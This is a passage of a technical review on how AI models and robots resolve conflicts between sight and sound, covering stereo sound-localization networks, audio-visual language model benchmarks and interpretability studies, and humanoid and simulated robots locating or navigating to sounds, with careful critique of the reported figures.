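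The influence was limited, though. With a grey picture, the stereo version located 10.3% of medium sources, barely better than chance, while people located 30.3%. The design may be partly at fault, because the regions of a grey picture all look alike, so even a sound embedding that encoded the direction "left" would have little to match.

It is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the second channel and how much from better training data, because the reported averages are doubtful. For medium objects, they are 17.9% for the original IS3, 25.6% for the single-channel retrained version and 30.0% for the stereo version. If correct, they would mean that most of the improvement came from the data. However, Jia and colleagues state that they leave out the vision-only condition, yet IS3's 17.9% matches its individual scores only if that condition is included. Without it, IS3's average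 is 8.9%, slightly below chance.

### Several objects of the same kind

A picture with several dogs is the clearest test of whether a model uses the direction of a sound, because it can't tell which dog barked just by recognising the bark. The first version gives these results for medium objects.

| | Pointed at the right object | Pointed at any object of the right kind |
|---|---|---|
| People | 63.9% | 99.1% |
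| Stereo version of IS3 | 14.3% | 89.5% |
| Original IS3 | 10.3% | 22.8% |
| Random pointing | 9.1% | 17.8% |

Retraining made the model far better at finding dogs but only a little better at finding the one that barked. Jia and colleagues take its score of 14.3% as a sign that it can locate sounds precisely, since random pointing would score 9.1%. But random pointing is easy to beat for a model that can already recognise dogs. If it landed on a dog 89.5% of the time and chose among the dogs at random, it would be right in at least 17.9% of trials, even if every picture had five dogs. It scored lower than that, perhaps because it tended to pick larger dogs over the medium-sized one that was barking.

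People may well be much better than the model at this task, but the size of the gap is uncertain because the human figures seem inconsistent. Jia and colleagues describe this condition as harder than the congruent one, yet people scored 63.9% in this condition and 56.6% in the congruent one. A supplementary table also lists much lower human scores for the several-object condition, including 18.2% and 30.5%. And if people clicked on the right kind of object 99.1% of the time in this condition, they should have scored nearly as high in the congruent condition, where the source was the only object of the right kind.

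The weak use of direction would make sense if most of the retraining examples were congruent pictures with one dog. The model could then get the answer from the dog alone, with little need to learn from the difference between the channels. In the first version, Jia and colleagues don't specify which conditions the retraining examples came from or how they kept training pictures apart from test pictures. The six test conditions account for all 1,003,747 pairs. If some pictures were used for both training and testing, the retrained model's scores are too high.

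### EchoPin

For the published version, Jia and colleagues made the simulated hearing more like a person's. They filtered the stereo sound to reproduce the effects of the outer ears, head and torso, which give clues to a sound's height as well as its left-right position. They then converted the filtered sound into a cochleagram, a picture of sound based on how the inner ear separates pitches.

According to the abstract, EchoPin outperforms models trained on standard audio-visual collections and, like people, locates sounds more precisely horizontally than vertically. The abstract includes no specific claim that EchoPin handles conflicts between sight and sound better. The sound, the model and its training all differ from those in the first version, so EchoPin's scores can't be inferred from the retrained IS3's.

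A network can learn to tell direction from sound alone when the input contains directional information. In *Deep neural network models of sound localization reveal how perception is adapted*, Francl and McDermott (2022) gave a network simulated human ears and trained it to locate sounds without any pictures. A robot could use a network of this kind to estimate a sound's direction before comparing the result with what its camera shows, so a picture of a silent dog could not affect the initial estimate.

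### From photographs to rooms

Even the congruent dog appears in a still photograph, so its jaw doesn't move in time with the bark, and people know that the picture isn't making the sound. They may therefore ignore it more readily than they would a real dog. A robot can also turn its head and listen again, which neither the people nor the models could do.

Jia and colleagues also didn't limit the distance between the silent dog and the source, and they pooled near and far trials. The scores therefore can't show whether the picture's influence faded with distance, as it should. The conflict results don't include how often wrong answers landed on the silent dog, which would be the most direct measure of being misled.

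Echoes in real rooms make sounds harder to locate. Montagne (2015), in *Investigating Compensatory Mechanisms for Sound Localization*, studied visual cues as one way listeners might compensate. If people weight each sense by its reliability, they might resist misleading pictures less in an echoing kitchen than they did over headphones.

*Supervising Sound Localization by In the wild Egomotion* (2025) notes that existing methods for locating stereo sound often struggle with real recordings. It proposes using the camera's movement to train an audio model. When a camera turns right, a stationary sound should shift left by the same angle. The training therefore rewards the model for predicting directions that change in step with the camera's movement, which a separate program estimates from the video. The source of the sound does not need to be in view, so a barking dog behind a parked car could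 serve as a training example.

Developers can also use the camera for a narrower purpose. *SoundLoc3D* (He, Shin and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to locate sound sources that may be invisible, such as gas leaks and faulty machinery. It combines a colour and depth camera with an acoustic camera, an array of microphones that maps where sound is coming from. The method assumes that each source lies on the surface of some object, so the picture can help by showing where the surfaces are, even if nothing in it looks like it would make the sound.

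In 2026, DCASE, which organises challenges in recognising and locating sounds, received 14 entries for an audio-only track and 15 for an audio-visual one, from eight teams in all. Comparing the tracks can help show what video adds to ordinary spatial recordings, but neither track replicates the experiment in which Jia and colleagues deliberately moved the bark away from the dog.

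## Audio-visual language models given mismatched sound and video

IS3 can only point at a place in a picture. An audio-visual language model answers in words, so a person can ask it about either sense. If a video shows a church bell while a dog barks on the soundtrack, the model should answer "a bell" to "What do you see?" and "a dog" to "What do you hear?" To answer "a dog", it has to recognise the bark and use the sound instead of the picture.

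### How sound and video reach the language model

A language model splits text into short pieces called tokens, represents each token as a list of numbers, and predicts which token comes next. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (Selvakumar, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way of adding sight and sound. A vision encoder divides the video frames into patches, and an audio encoder does the same with the sound's spectrogram. Small trained networks called adapters then convert the patches' embeddings into tokens that the language model can process like words. Omni-modal models such as Qwen2.5-Omni, which accept text, images, video and sound, arrange the video and audio tokens along a shared timeline (*CAD*, 2026).

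The language model passes the whole sequence through a stack of layers. In each layer, every token gathers information from earlier tokens by attention. After the last layer, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, adds one token to the sequence and repeats. Each word of the answer can therefore draw on the picture, the sound and the question, even when the question is only about the sound. The model has to learn from its training examples that the word "hear" means the answer should come from the audio tokens.

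Ma and Lin (2026), in *Seeing What Should Be Heard*, express the requirement as a formula. For a question $q$ about a sound $a$, replacing the picture $v$ with any other picture $v'$ should leave the probability of every answer unchanged:

$$p(\text{answer}\mid q,a,v) = p(\text{answer}\mid q,a,v')$$

Ordinary videos cannot show whether a model uses the soundtrack, because a model that sees a dog and guesses "barking" is usually right. The guess fails when the dog is silent. *The Curse of Multi-Modalities* (2024) gives the example of a model that reports the sound of hammering because a hammer is visible, although the soundtrack contains no hammering.

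*AVHBench* (2024) is a benchmark for errors of this kind, and many later studies use it. Some of its yes-or-no questions test whether a model reports sounds because of what is visible, or objects because of what is audible. Others test whether the model can tell if sound and video match, and a separate task requires a caption. The models of 2024 made more mistakes about sounds than about objects, and they did no better than chance on the matching questions. Selvakumar and colleagues object that a model can often answer AVHBench's questions from the sound or the video alone.

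### Swapping the soundtrack

Chen, Chakka and colleagues (2025), in *Some Modalities are More Equal Than Others*, built MMA-Bench to test models on sight and sound separately. They started with 20,371 clips from AudioSet's evaluation set and removed sound categories with unclear sources, such as hissing. Qwen2.5-Omni then checked each remaining clip with four yes-or-no questions, and people reviewed the 1,102 clips that passed. This left 658 clips in which a single visible object makes the sound. Chen and colleagues then made a copy of each clip with a soundtrack from a different kind of event, bringing the total to 1,316 clips covering 49 kinds of sound.

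For each question, the model receives the picture, the sound and a list of possible classes. It picks the class that best describes the picture for one question and the sound for the other. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Picture question, matched clip | Picture question, swapped sound | Sound question, matched clip | Sound question, swapped sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
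| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.9 | 95.3 | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 94.9 | 94.1 | 59.2 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-Omni (30B) | 92.9 | 83.7 | 57.4 | 14.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (7B) | 76.7 | 58.7 | 46.6 | 25.2 |
| VideoLLaMA 2 | 56.4 | 36.1 | 36.1 | 18.5 |
| PandaGPT | 28.8 | 29.8 | 13.1 | 1.2 |

Swapping the sound lowered Qwen2.5-Omni's scores by 18 percentage points on picture questions and 21 on sound questions. VideoLLaMA 2's scores fell by 20 and 18 points, respectively. In both models, sound and video interfered with each other.

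Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's and PandaGPT's answers about the picture hardly changed on mismatched clips, but their accuracy on sound fell to 4.0% and 1.2%. Chen and colleagues call these scores near random. A model that names the visible object whatever the question would also be expected to score this low, since that answer is right for a matched clip and wrong for nearly every mismatched one. PandaGPT's accuracy could not fall far, because it named only 13% of sounds correctly even when the picture matched.

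A swap takes away a helpful picture as well as adding a wrong one, so a drop in accuracy does not by itself show that the picture overrode the sound. Chen and colleagues' test with black frames helps to separate the two effects. Without any picture, Qwen2.5-Omni named 33.7% of the sounds. So of the 21 points it lost after the swap, about 13 came from losing the matching picture and about 8 from seeing a wrong one. Much of the drop therefore came from how few sounds the model could recognise from audio alone.

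Silencing the soundtrack gave a stranger result. According to Chen and colleagues' table, Qwen2.5-Omni then answered 54.4% of the sound questions "correctly", more than when it had the sound. It must have inferred the answers from the picture. (Their text gives 46.6% for the silent clips, which is the score for clips with sound and is probably a slip.)

A false caption misled Qwen2.5-Omni even more than a wrong soundtrack did. When Chen and colleagues put a false caption before the question and left the sound and video matched, the model's accuracy fell to 37.8% on pictures and 12.0% on sounds.

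Chen and colleagues presented the study at the CVPR computer-vision conference in June 2026, but all the models in it date from 2025 or earlier.

### Training a model to follow the question

Chen and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Omni on swapped clips. They paired each of 1,207 matched clips from AudioSet's training set with its own soundtrack and ten others, which made 13,277 examples. The model had to answer both the picture question and the sound question for every example. They used LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small additions to it.

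On swapped clips, accuracy rose from 58.7% to 94.4% for pictures and from 25.2% to 79.8% for sounds. Part of the improvement on sounds came from better recognition, since the model now named 82.5% of sounds when the frames were black, up from 33.7%. A wrong picture now lowered its accuracy on sounds by only about 3 points compared with black frames, so it had also learned to keep the picture from influencing its answers.

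Chen and colleagues conclude that targeted training works better than making models larger. The comparison gives their model an advantage, because it was trained on the same two questions with clips from the same collection, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Omni were not.

The training also helped somewhat on AVHBench, which was not used in the training. Accuracy rose from 71.7% to 79.9% on questions about sounds suggested by the video, and from 80.7% to 85.3% on questions about objects suggested by the sound. But on questions about whether sound and video matched, accuracy stayed at 49.57%, as it would if the model gave the same answer to every such question before and after training. Learning to answer from one sense did not teach the model to compare the two, so this training would not help a robot that has to report whether sight and sound match.

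### Muted instruments

Ye, Zeng and colleagues (2025) made a smaller test called AV-ConfuseBench in *When Eyes and Ears Disagree*. For one part, they took 39 videos of several instruments playing together and muted one instrument. They told the model that an instrument was muted, then asked whether there was, for example, a cello sound. The right answer to all 73 questions was "no".

VideoLLaMA 2 answered correctly 2.7% of the time, Qwen2.5-Omni 9.6%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 28.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 68.5%. The correct answer was always "no", so these figures measure only how often each model said "no". A model that tended to answer "yes" would score badly even if the picture had no influence on it. Also asking about instruments that were still audible would have separated this tendency from the influence of the picture.

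For the other part, Ye and colleagues replaced the soundtracks of 20 videos with wind, birdsong, rain, thunder or an electric drill, and asked the models to describe what they saw and heard. A language model graded the descriptions from 0 to 5. Descriptions of the picture scored between 3.9 and 4.8, and descriptions of the sound between 0.9 and 2.8. Models can't raise their scores on this task by habitually answering "yes" or "no". But the table has no scores for the original soundtracks, so some of the gap may exist because the models are poor at recognizing sounds even when they match the video.

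The RL-CoMM training method uses a second model that receives the sound but not the video. This audio model is also given the question and the correct answer, and it describes the sounds relevant to them. The model being trained, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B, makes several attempts at each question. In each attempt, it describes the sound, describes the video and gives its answer in separate sections.

Every attempt earns a reward with three parts. One is for following the format. Another is for a right answer accompanied by a description of the sound close enough to the audio model's. The third depends on how well the descriptions of sound and picture fit together, with a bonus for a right answer. The program compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with those of the other attempts at the same question:

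$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{standard deviation}(r)}$$

Training makes attempts with a positive $A_i$ more likely and the others less likely. A further stage trains the model on the correct answers and pushes it to assign less probability to alternatives.

On MUSIC-AVQA, a set of questions about musical performances, RL-CoMM raised accuracy on questions that need both senses from 55.0% to 79.5%, compared with 70.4% for ordinary training on the right answers. Sight and sound mostly agree in these natural videos. When they conflict, RL-CoMM's reward for descriptions that fit together could do harm, since accurate descriptions of a bell and a bark do not fit together. However, Ye and colleagues also report gains on tests of audio-visual hallucination.

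### Following the sound through the layers

When a model names the visible object instead of the sound, it may have failed to recognise the sound, or recognised it but not used it. Selvakumar and colleagues examined the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B to find out which.

Researchers took 500 clips from AudioCaps, a collection of YouTube clips with human descriptions of the sound, and replaced the soundtrack in half of them. They asked an audio-visual language model to describe what it saw and heard, then had another language model score its answers against the human descriptions. Those scores correlated well with people's ratings (0.82 for sound). The model's descriptions of sound scored 60% on clips with matching soundtracks and 23% on clips with replaced ones.

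To see what the model had registered about the sound, they used a method called the logit lens. A language model's last step multiplies the numbers at a token's position, $h$, by a matrix $W_U$ to get a score for every word. The logit lens applies the same matrix to the numbers from an earlier layer $\ell$:

$$p^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U h^{(\ell)}\right)$$

The softmax turns the scores into probabilities. At the positions of the audio tokens, the most probable words included "keyboard", "horse" and "engine", sometimes in Chinese. The most probable words covered 61.4% of the sounds in the human descriptions, even when the model's written answer left the sounds out. The comparison with 23% overstates the gap somewhat, because the lens has many chances to produce the right word across the many audio tokens, and wrong words are not penalized.

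The lens shows that the information is present, but not why the answer omits it. To investigate why, Selvakumar and colleagues set the attention from each new word of the answer to all the video tokens to zero in only nine neighbouring layers, then scored the new description. They repeated this at different depths, for both video and audio tokens.

Blocking the video in the last layers improved the descriptions of sound on swapped clips, which is direct evidence that visual information was interfering with the answer at that point. The size of the improvement is less clear. Selvakumar and colleagues describe it as a recovery of "approximately 50% relative performance", close to the level on matched clips. A score of 23% would reach about 35% if it rose by half, or about 42% if half of the loss came back. Neither is close to the 60% scored on matched clips, but the blocking experiment used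 a different prompt ("describe what you hear"), so its starting score may not have been 23%.

Blocking the audio tokens cut the sound score by up to half on swapped clips but by only about 10% on matched clips, because the model could describe most of the matched sounds from the picture. A good description of an ordinary video is therefore poor evidence that a model used the soundtrack.

Selvakumar and colleagues suspect that the preference for vision comes from training, during which one sense can come to dominate. They gave Qwen2.5-VL, a related model that cannot process audio, the words Qwen2.5-Omni had already written and checked which word it would choose next. For words describing sounds, Qwen2.5-Omni's word was Qwen2.5-VL's first choice 66% of the time and among its top three 85% of the time. The results fit this suspicion, but they include matched clips, in which the visible object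 was making the sound, and the preceding words can also make the next one easy to predict.

### When VideoLLaMA 2 settles on an answer

Sudheer and colleagues applied the logit lens to VideoLLaMA 2 as it judged whether sound and video matched. For each of 1,281 conflicting clips, they found the layer after which the model's top choice stopped changing. This was around layer 25.5, give or take one, near the end of the network.

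Sudheer and colleagues also looked for the parts of the model that handle conflict. Each layer contains several attention heads, which gather information separately. The researchers switched off one head at a time in layers 14 to 27 by replacing its output with its average output, then ran the model on 100 conflicting clips. Switching off any of 21 heads in layers 15 to 18 made the answers worse. They suggest that the model detects the conflict in these layers and that a habitual answer later overrides that detection.

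The evidence for this is thin. A head counted as resolving conflict if switching it off raised the failure rate by at least one percentage point, or one clip in 100. Sudheer and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate this threshold statistically. A failure meant that the output did not exactly match "Yes" or "No", so a head that helps the model keep to the format could be miscounted as one that resolves conflict. The researchers also report the settling point only for conflicting clips. If the model settles just as late on matched clips, the timing has nothing to do with conflict. They describe the link between the early heads and the late settling as a correlation and propose experiments to test it.

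Attempts to fix the problem by aligning sound and video more closely only changed which answer the model gave more often. After the simplest version of the training, the model was right on 55.5% of the AVHBench questions whose answer was "yes" and 44.1% of those whose answer was "no". After the most elaborate version, the figures were 35.1% and 65.2%. Overall accuracy stayed at about 50%.

Another model, InternVideo2, had an accuracy of 60.1% on the full benchmark and 27.8% on the conflicting clips. Sudheer and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the conflict actively misled the model. But the right answer for 92% of the conflicting clips was "no", so a model that answered "yes" three times out of four, whatever the clip, would score about the same on them.

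Sudheer and colleagues also report that conflict made InternVideo2 ignore the yes-or-no format in 1,108 of 6,408 cases (17.3%). But these cases were probably captioning prompts, for which "yes" or "no" would be the wrong kind of answer. Ma and Lin count 5,302 AVHBench questions, the same as the number of yes-or-no answers that Sudheer and colleagues scored for InternVideo2. That leaves 1,106 items, almost exactly the number of reported failures.

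A separate abstract, *Prior Dominance in Audio-Visual LLMs*, covers the same model and reports the same 21 heads, settling layer, and 32.3-point and 17.3% figures. The two almost certainly describe one set of experiments, so the abstract does not count as a replication. It also makes a stronger claim, that the model detects the conflict early and overwrites it.

*Senses Wide Shut* (Nguyen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers independent evidence that models can detect a mismatch without acting on it, although the mismatch it tests is between the question and the video. The researchers questioned models on 500 film clips, changing one detail in the question, such as the colour of a shirt. Simple classifiers could often detect the false detail from a model's internal numbers, with up to 86% accuracy for visual details (excluding one model with anomalous results). Yet seven of the eight open models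 rejected at most 16.2% of the false visual details and 6.6% of the false sounds. A classifier given only the text of the questions reached 73% for visual details, so the wording partly revealed which details were false. After the researchers removed what the text could predict, a modest signal remained for vision and a weaker one for sound.

### Tests of newer models

Most of the evidence so far comes from models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, and larger or newer ones might do better. In *When Vision Speaks for Sound* (May 2026), Wen, Mo and colleagues tested six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, on videos of accidents such as falls and crashes. They shifted the soundtrack in time, muted it, or replaced it with one from another video. The table shows the percentage of correct judgements for the original and altered videos.

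| Model | Timing, original | Timing, shifted | Sound present, original | Sound present, muted | Source, original | Source, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.9 | 46.5 | 100.0 | 13.4 | 93.6 | 18.3 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 83.8 | 13.7 | 100.0 | 19.0 | 95.8 | 4.9 |
| Nemotron 3 Omni | 35.9 | 26.8 | 66.2 | 4.2 | 88.7 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 100.0 | 1.4 | 95.1 | 0.0 | 75.4 | 37.3 |
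| Ming-Omni 2.0 | 54.2 | 20.1 | 95.7 | 54.9 | 90.1 | 15.5 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.9 | 9.9 | 99.3 | 2.1 | 89.4 | 15.3 |

Scores on the original videos help show whether a model can detect a mismatch or just gives the same answer every time. Qwen3-Omni scored 100% on the timing of the original videos but only 1.4% when the sound was shifted, because it almost always answered that sound and picture were in time. For swapped soundtracks, a model that called every pair a match would average 50% over the original and swapped videos, and all six models averaged between 50% and 57%. So two years after AVHBench, the models, including a leading commercial one, were still little better than guessing at telling a match from a mismatch.

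Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised only 13.4% of Wen and colleagues' muted videos, while the older Gemini 2.5 Pro got 68.5% on Ye and colleagues' muted instruments. This need not mean that Gemini got worse, because Ye and colleagues' prompt warned that an instrument was muted, and their videos had other instruments playing. Wen and colleagues also queried GPT-5.5 but left it out of the comparison because the interface they used did not accept sound from a video.

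Other 2026 tests had similar results. In April, *AVID* (2026) inserted conflicts into 11,200 long videos and asked models to find them. The passages the best existing model chose overlapped with the altered ones by only 26.2% on average, compared with 36.1% for a model trained for the task. In June, *AVI-Bench* (2026) found that most models gave better answers about one sense when the other was removed.

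Newer models can use sound, however. *OmniReasoning* (September 2026) compared Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, which received sound and video, with Qwen3.5-Plus, which received only video. On Daily-Omni, a benchmark of ordinary audio-visual clips, the first scored 84.6% and the second 68.8%. The models differ in more than their inputs, but a gap that large suggests that sound helped when it matched the video.

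Newer models can also do well when the sound is misleading. *C3PO* (Mukherjee, Negi and colleagues, 2026), published in August, presents a test whose tasks include videos with false spoken commentary, such as a voice confidently blaming something other than the cause shown in the video. On the conflict tasks that combine video, sound and text, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 65.0% correctly, Qwen3-Omni 36.7% and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni 12.0%. The answers were free text, so a habit of answering "yes" could not raise a model's score, but a preference for vision could, because the picture is right in tasks with false commentary. Gemini may have had a further advantage because a closely related model, Gemini 3 Pro, wrote the questions.

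Ma and Lin's test, from September 2026, avoids most of the problems with answer formats. It does not rely on what the model writes. Instead, it compares the probabilities the model gives to two possible answers. The researchers take two examples with the same question but different answers, such as "Is there a cello sound?" for a cello and for a trumpet. They then combine each picture with each sound and calculate a margin $m$ for all four pairs, equal to the log probability of "yes" minus that of "no". With the picture first in each subscript and the sound second (c for cello, t for trumpet), the effects of sound and picture are

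$$E_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{cc}-m_{ct})+(m_{tc}-m_{tt})\right], \qquad E_V = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(m_{cc}-m_{tc})+(m_{ct}-m_{tt})\right]$$

The picture's share of the total effect is $|E_V|/(|E_A|+|E_V|)$, which should be zero for a question about sound. Suppose the margin is 2 when the sound and picture are both of a cello, −2 when both are of a trumpet, and 0 when they disagree. Both effects are then 2, so the picture's share is 0.5. The sound and picture cancel out on the conflicting pairs, as they can when a network adds their scores.

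Ma and Lin found roughly this. The share was 0.50 for HumanOmniV2, a reasoning model built on Qwen2.5-Omni, 0.55 for another model they trained from the same base, and close to one half for MiniCPM-o 2.6. These are older models, and the test used still images, mostly of musical performances. But the result shows that the picture already influenced the probabilities before the models wrote an answer.

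Ma and Lin then trained their model on all four combinations, using the sense each question asked about to determine the right answer. On questions held back until the end, the picture's share fell from 0.56 to 0.22, and written answers to conflicting pairs followed the sound 13.7 percentage points more often. Accuracy also rose by 7.2 points on AVHBench's questions about whether a sound and a picture match, although the training had included no such questions.

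## Robots that act on what they hear and see

When a robot misjudges where a sound came from, it turns its head or drives off in response, which changes what it sees and hears next. The movement can correct the mistake or reinforce it, whereas a language model that names the wrong sound usually only gives a wrong answer.

The robot from the earlier worked example can do either. It sees a silent dog straight ahead and hears a bark from 30° to the right. For simplicity, suppose that its measurements happen to be exact. If it always fuses the two senses, with 16/17 of the weight on the camera, it places the bark 1.8° to the right and turns that far. The dog is now 1.8° to its left and the bark 28.2° to its right, so the next fused estimate is

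$$\frac{16}{17}\times(-1.8°) + \frac{1}{17}\times 28.2° \approx 0°$$

By its own calculation, the robot is now facing the bark. It stops, and listening again from the same position won't change the answer.

A robot that uses Körding and colleagues' causal inference model first turns 25.6°, which leaves the bark 4.4° to its right. If it expects sounds to lie near wherever its head is pointing, it measures again, turns another 3.7° and ends up less than 1° from the source. Its first turn was also wrong, but it kept the direction of the sound separate from the direction of the dog, so the remaining error showed up in the next measurement.

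Moving can also give a robot information that a single measurement lacks. A sound ahead on the right can produce the same delay between two microphones as a sound behind on the right. If the robot turns right, the delay shrinks for the sound in front and grows for the sound behind. A robot that hears a dog barking behind a parked car can drive around the car and see the dog.

### An iCub that learned from people's answers

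Parisi and colleagues gave people and an iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, the same task in front of the same screen. Four animated figures sat at a table, 11° and 33° to the left and right of centre, with a loudspeaker behind each mouth. On each trial, one loudspeaker played a voice speaking three syllables. In some trials all the figures stayed still, and in others one moved its lips, an arm or both. There were also trials in which one figure moved its lips while another moved an arm. Thirty-three people completed 600 trials each, pressing a key to show which figure they thought had spoken.

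People chose wrongly in 7% of trials when the movement and the voice came from the same figure, and in 56% to 64% when they came from different figures, depending on which two. Random guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time. Moving lips misled people more than a moving arm did, although the arm was easier to see.

The error rate was still 56% when the voice and the movement were at opposite ends of the table, 66° apart. A flash's effect on where people hear a sound is much weaker by 20° to 25°, but Parisi and colleagues suggest that people combine lip movements and speech over much larger distances because the two are so closely associated. Distance still mattered in a companion experiment by Fu and colleagues on the same kind of screen. With a male voice, their measure of errors caused by the moving figure fell from 70% to 79% for neighbouring figures to 41% for the two at the ends.

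Individual accuracy also varied widely, from 28% to 98%. The 14 people who said they had mostly listened were wrong in 20% of trials, compared with 54% for the nine who said they had mostly looked.

The robot had a microphone in each ear, and its network received the sound as two spectrograms. A program averaged all the camera frames from a trial into one small grey image of the scene, plus one grey image of each face. A moving mouth or arm left a blur in the average. Averaging removed the timing, so the network had no information about whether the lips moved in step with the syllables. This made no difference in this experiment, because the movement always coincided with the voice.

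Training had two stages. In the first, one part of the network learned to find the loudspeaker that was playing, another to find moving lips, and a third to find a moving arm. In the second, a further layer learned to combine the three and choose the same figure a person had chosen on that trial, even if that choice was wrong. Parisi and colleagues trained 33 versions, each on the 19,200 answers of 32 people, and kept the remaining person's answers for testing.

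The robot's overall error rate did not differ significantly from people's (p = 0.26), though there could still be a difference too small for the study to detect. Like people's errors, the robot's leaned towards the moving figure in every type of conflict. But the figures' positions affected the robot's errors differently. Parisi and colleagues attribute this to the robot's camera, whose image is equally sharp everywhere, whereas human vision is sharpest in the centre.

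By this measure the robot did well because it copied people's mistakes. On more than half of the conflict trials, the second stage of training rewarded it for choosing the wrong figure, although the first stage had taught part of the network to find the voice. A robot that must turn towards a speaker should learn from the speaker's true position in both stages. It would also do better not to learn from the average response of people who listened and people who looked, since the listeners made far fewer mistakes.

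The human habit of following moving lips was a poor strategy in this experiment. The voice and the lips could each be in four positions, which makes 16 combinations, and the two coincide in only four of them. There were 100 combinations across all the conditions and 200 trials in each session, so each combination probably came up twice. If so, on trials where only the lips moved, they gave no information about where the voice was, and the best policy was to ignore them. In an ordinary kitchen, the habit would usually be right, because the person whose lips are moving is usually the one talking. A robot that copies people therefore learns a rule that works in ordinary scenes, where sight and sound agree, but fails when they don't.

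The robot responded by choosing one of four positions. The experiment didn't test what would happen if the robot turned towards its choice and listened again.

### An iCub and a misleading glance

In a later experiment, an iCub head moved only its eyes. Thirty-seven people did the task first. They saw three animated figures whose medical masks hid their lips. For 0.4 seconds, the middle figure glanced left or right or kept looking straight ahead. Then the figure on the left or the right said "hello", and people pressed a key to show which side the voice came from. The middle figure glanced towards the speaker as often as away.

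People were slightly faster when the glance was correct, taking 466 milliseconds on average compared with 485 milliseconds when there was no glance. A misleading glance did not slow them down, as they also averaged 485 milliseconds in that case. They were wrong in only 2% to 3% of trials.

The robot received video from one camera and a second of sound from a microphone in each ear. Separate networks estimated where the middle figure was looking and which part of the picture the sound came from. The sound network had learned from 500 clips of people playing instruments, with the positions of the sounds marked. A final network combined these estimates into a map, and the robot's eyes turned to the map's highest point. The final network had learned from recordings of where people look when watching videos, so its target, like the first iCub's, was human behaviour, and people often look at things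 that make no sound.

The robot was wrong in 37% of trials with a correct glance, 38% with no glance and 41% with a misleading one. The researchers emphasise that a misleading glance raised the robot's error rate by 4 points over a correct one, compared with 1 point for people, and this difference was statistically significant. But the 37% error rate with a correct glance is the more serious problem. Random guessing between left and right would give 50%. Most of the robot's errors therefore had nothing to do with conflict between sight and sound. One likely cause is the noise of the robot's own machinery, which the researchers say made sounds harder to locate.

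Each trial began with the robot's eyes where the previous trial had left them, so a wrong movement affected the next picture. But the robot couldn't use that picture to correct its mistake, because the next trial had a new voice and a new answer. The robot also heard through headphones, so even turning its head wouldn't have changed the sound.

### Walking towards a sound

A robot that crosses a house to reach a sound has many chances to correct itself. In *Semantic Audio-Visual Navigation in Continuous Environments*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested simulated robots on this task in digital copies of real buildings. An object starts to make a sound, such as a chair creaking, and the robot has to stop within a metre of the object. At each step the robot can move forward 25 cm, turn 15° or stop. It receives two-channel sound, a colour image, a depth image and its own position.

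The sound lasts 15 seconds on average. Each step takes a quarter of a second, so the robot can take about 60 steps before the sound stops. But even the shortest route takes 78 steps on average, so the robot often has to finish the trip without hearing the target.

Zeng and colleagues' model, MAGNet, combines a memory of what it has heard with a record of its own movements, so it can update its estimate of the target's direction even after the sound has stopped. MAGNet reached the target in 37.7% of episodes, compared with 25.6% for the best earlier method. Its success rate fell to 33.9% without the memory and to 34.3% without the information about its movements.

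While the target was sounding and MAGNet had identified it, the model's estimate of its direction was off by 37° on average. An error that large would leave the robot facing the wrong way if it only turned its head once. It matters less on a long walk, because the robot hears the target again every quarter of a second from a slightly different place and can correct its estimate. It can't make these corrections once the sound stops. To measure how much this affects success, the researchers gave a version of the robot the target's true position. It succeeded in 41.4% of episodes when it had the position only while the target was sounding, and in 75.0% when it had it until the end.

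They then added a second sound, such as a ringing phone, that started and stopped with the first. Although they also told the robot what kind of object to look for, MAGNet's success rate fell to 19.3%, barely above the earlier method's 18.5%. MAGNet stopped at the source of the wrong sound in 7.8% of episodes, more often than any other method compared.

The second sound raised MAGNet's failure rate by 18.4 points, and trips to the wrong source can account for less than half of that increase. More often, the robot didn't reach either source. Its average error in direction rose from 37° to 48°, which suggests that the second sound mainly made the robot less accurate at locating the first.

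This test used competing sounds, and nothing the robot saw contradicted what it heard. Stopping at a silent chair while a different chair was creaking counted as a failure. Sight and sound would truly conflict about location there, but the results don't separate such cases from other failures.

### A request spoken only once

*Audio-Visual Rearrangement* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes a harder task for a simulated robot. One of several people in a house asks for something, for example by saying that they are thirsty. The robot has to find a suitable object and bring it to that person or, in some episodes, put it on the table nearest to them.

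The person speaks only once, so the robot can't listen again as it gets closer. It stores the sound it heard at the start and recalculates the speaker's direction from how far it has moved and turned since. Each recalculation starts from the original recording, not the previous estimate, so small errors don't build up. But if the first estimate was wrong, moving won't improve it. In a separate test, the estimated direction was off by 19° on average. For a speaker 7 metres away, that is about 2.4 metres to one side, where somebody else might be standing.

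Two-channel sound more than doubled the robot's success rate in unfamiliar houses, from 3.5% of episodes with single-channel sound to 7.5%. Updating the direction as the robot moved raised the rate to 11.0%, and further training on related tasks raised it to 17.0%.

Guo and colleagues then played a household noise elsewhere in the building, as loud as the request and at least 2 metres from the speaker. Overall success in the same 200 episodes fell from 17.0% to 6.5%. The reported percentages are enough to calculate how many episodes reached each stage.

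| | Request alone | Request with a competing sound |
|---|---|---|
| Picked up any object | 145 | 129 |
| Picked up a suitable object | 69 | 48 |
| Delivered it correctly | 34 | 13 |

The competing sound made the robot worse at both picking up suitable objects and delivering them. If the robot had still delivered about half of the suitable objects it picked up, as it did without the noise, it would have completed about 24 of the 48 deliveries. Of the 21 successes it lost, roughly ten came from picking up fewer suitable objects and 11 from delivering a smaller share of them. A robot may fetch the wrong object if it mishears the words, or take the right object to the wrong person if it misjudges where the voice came from.

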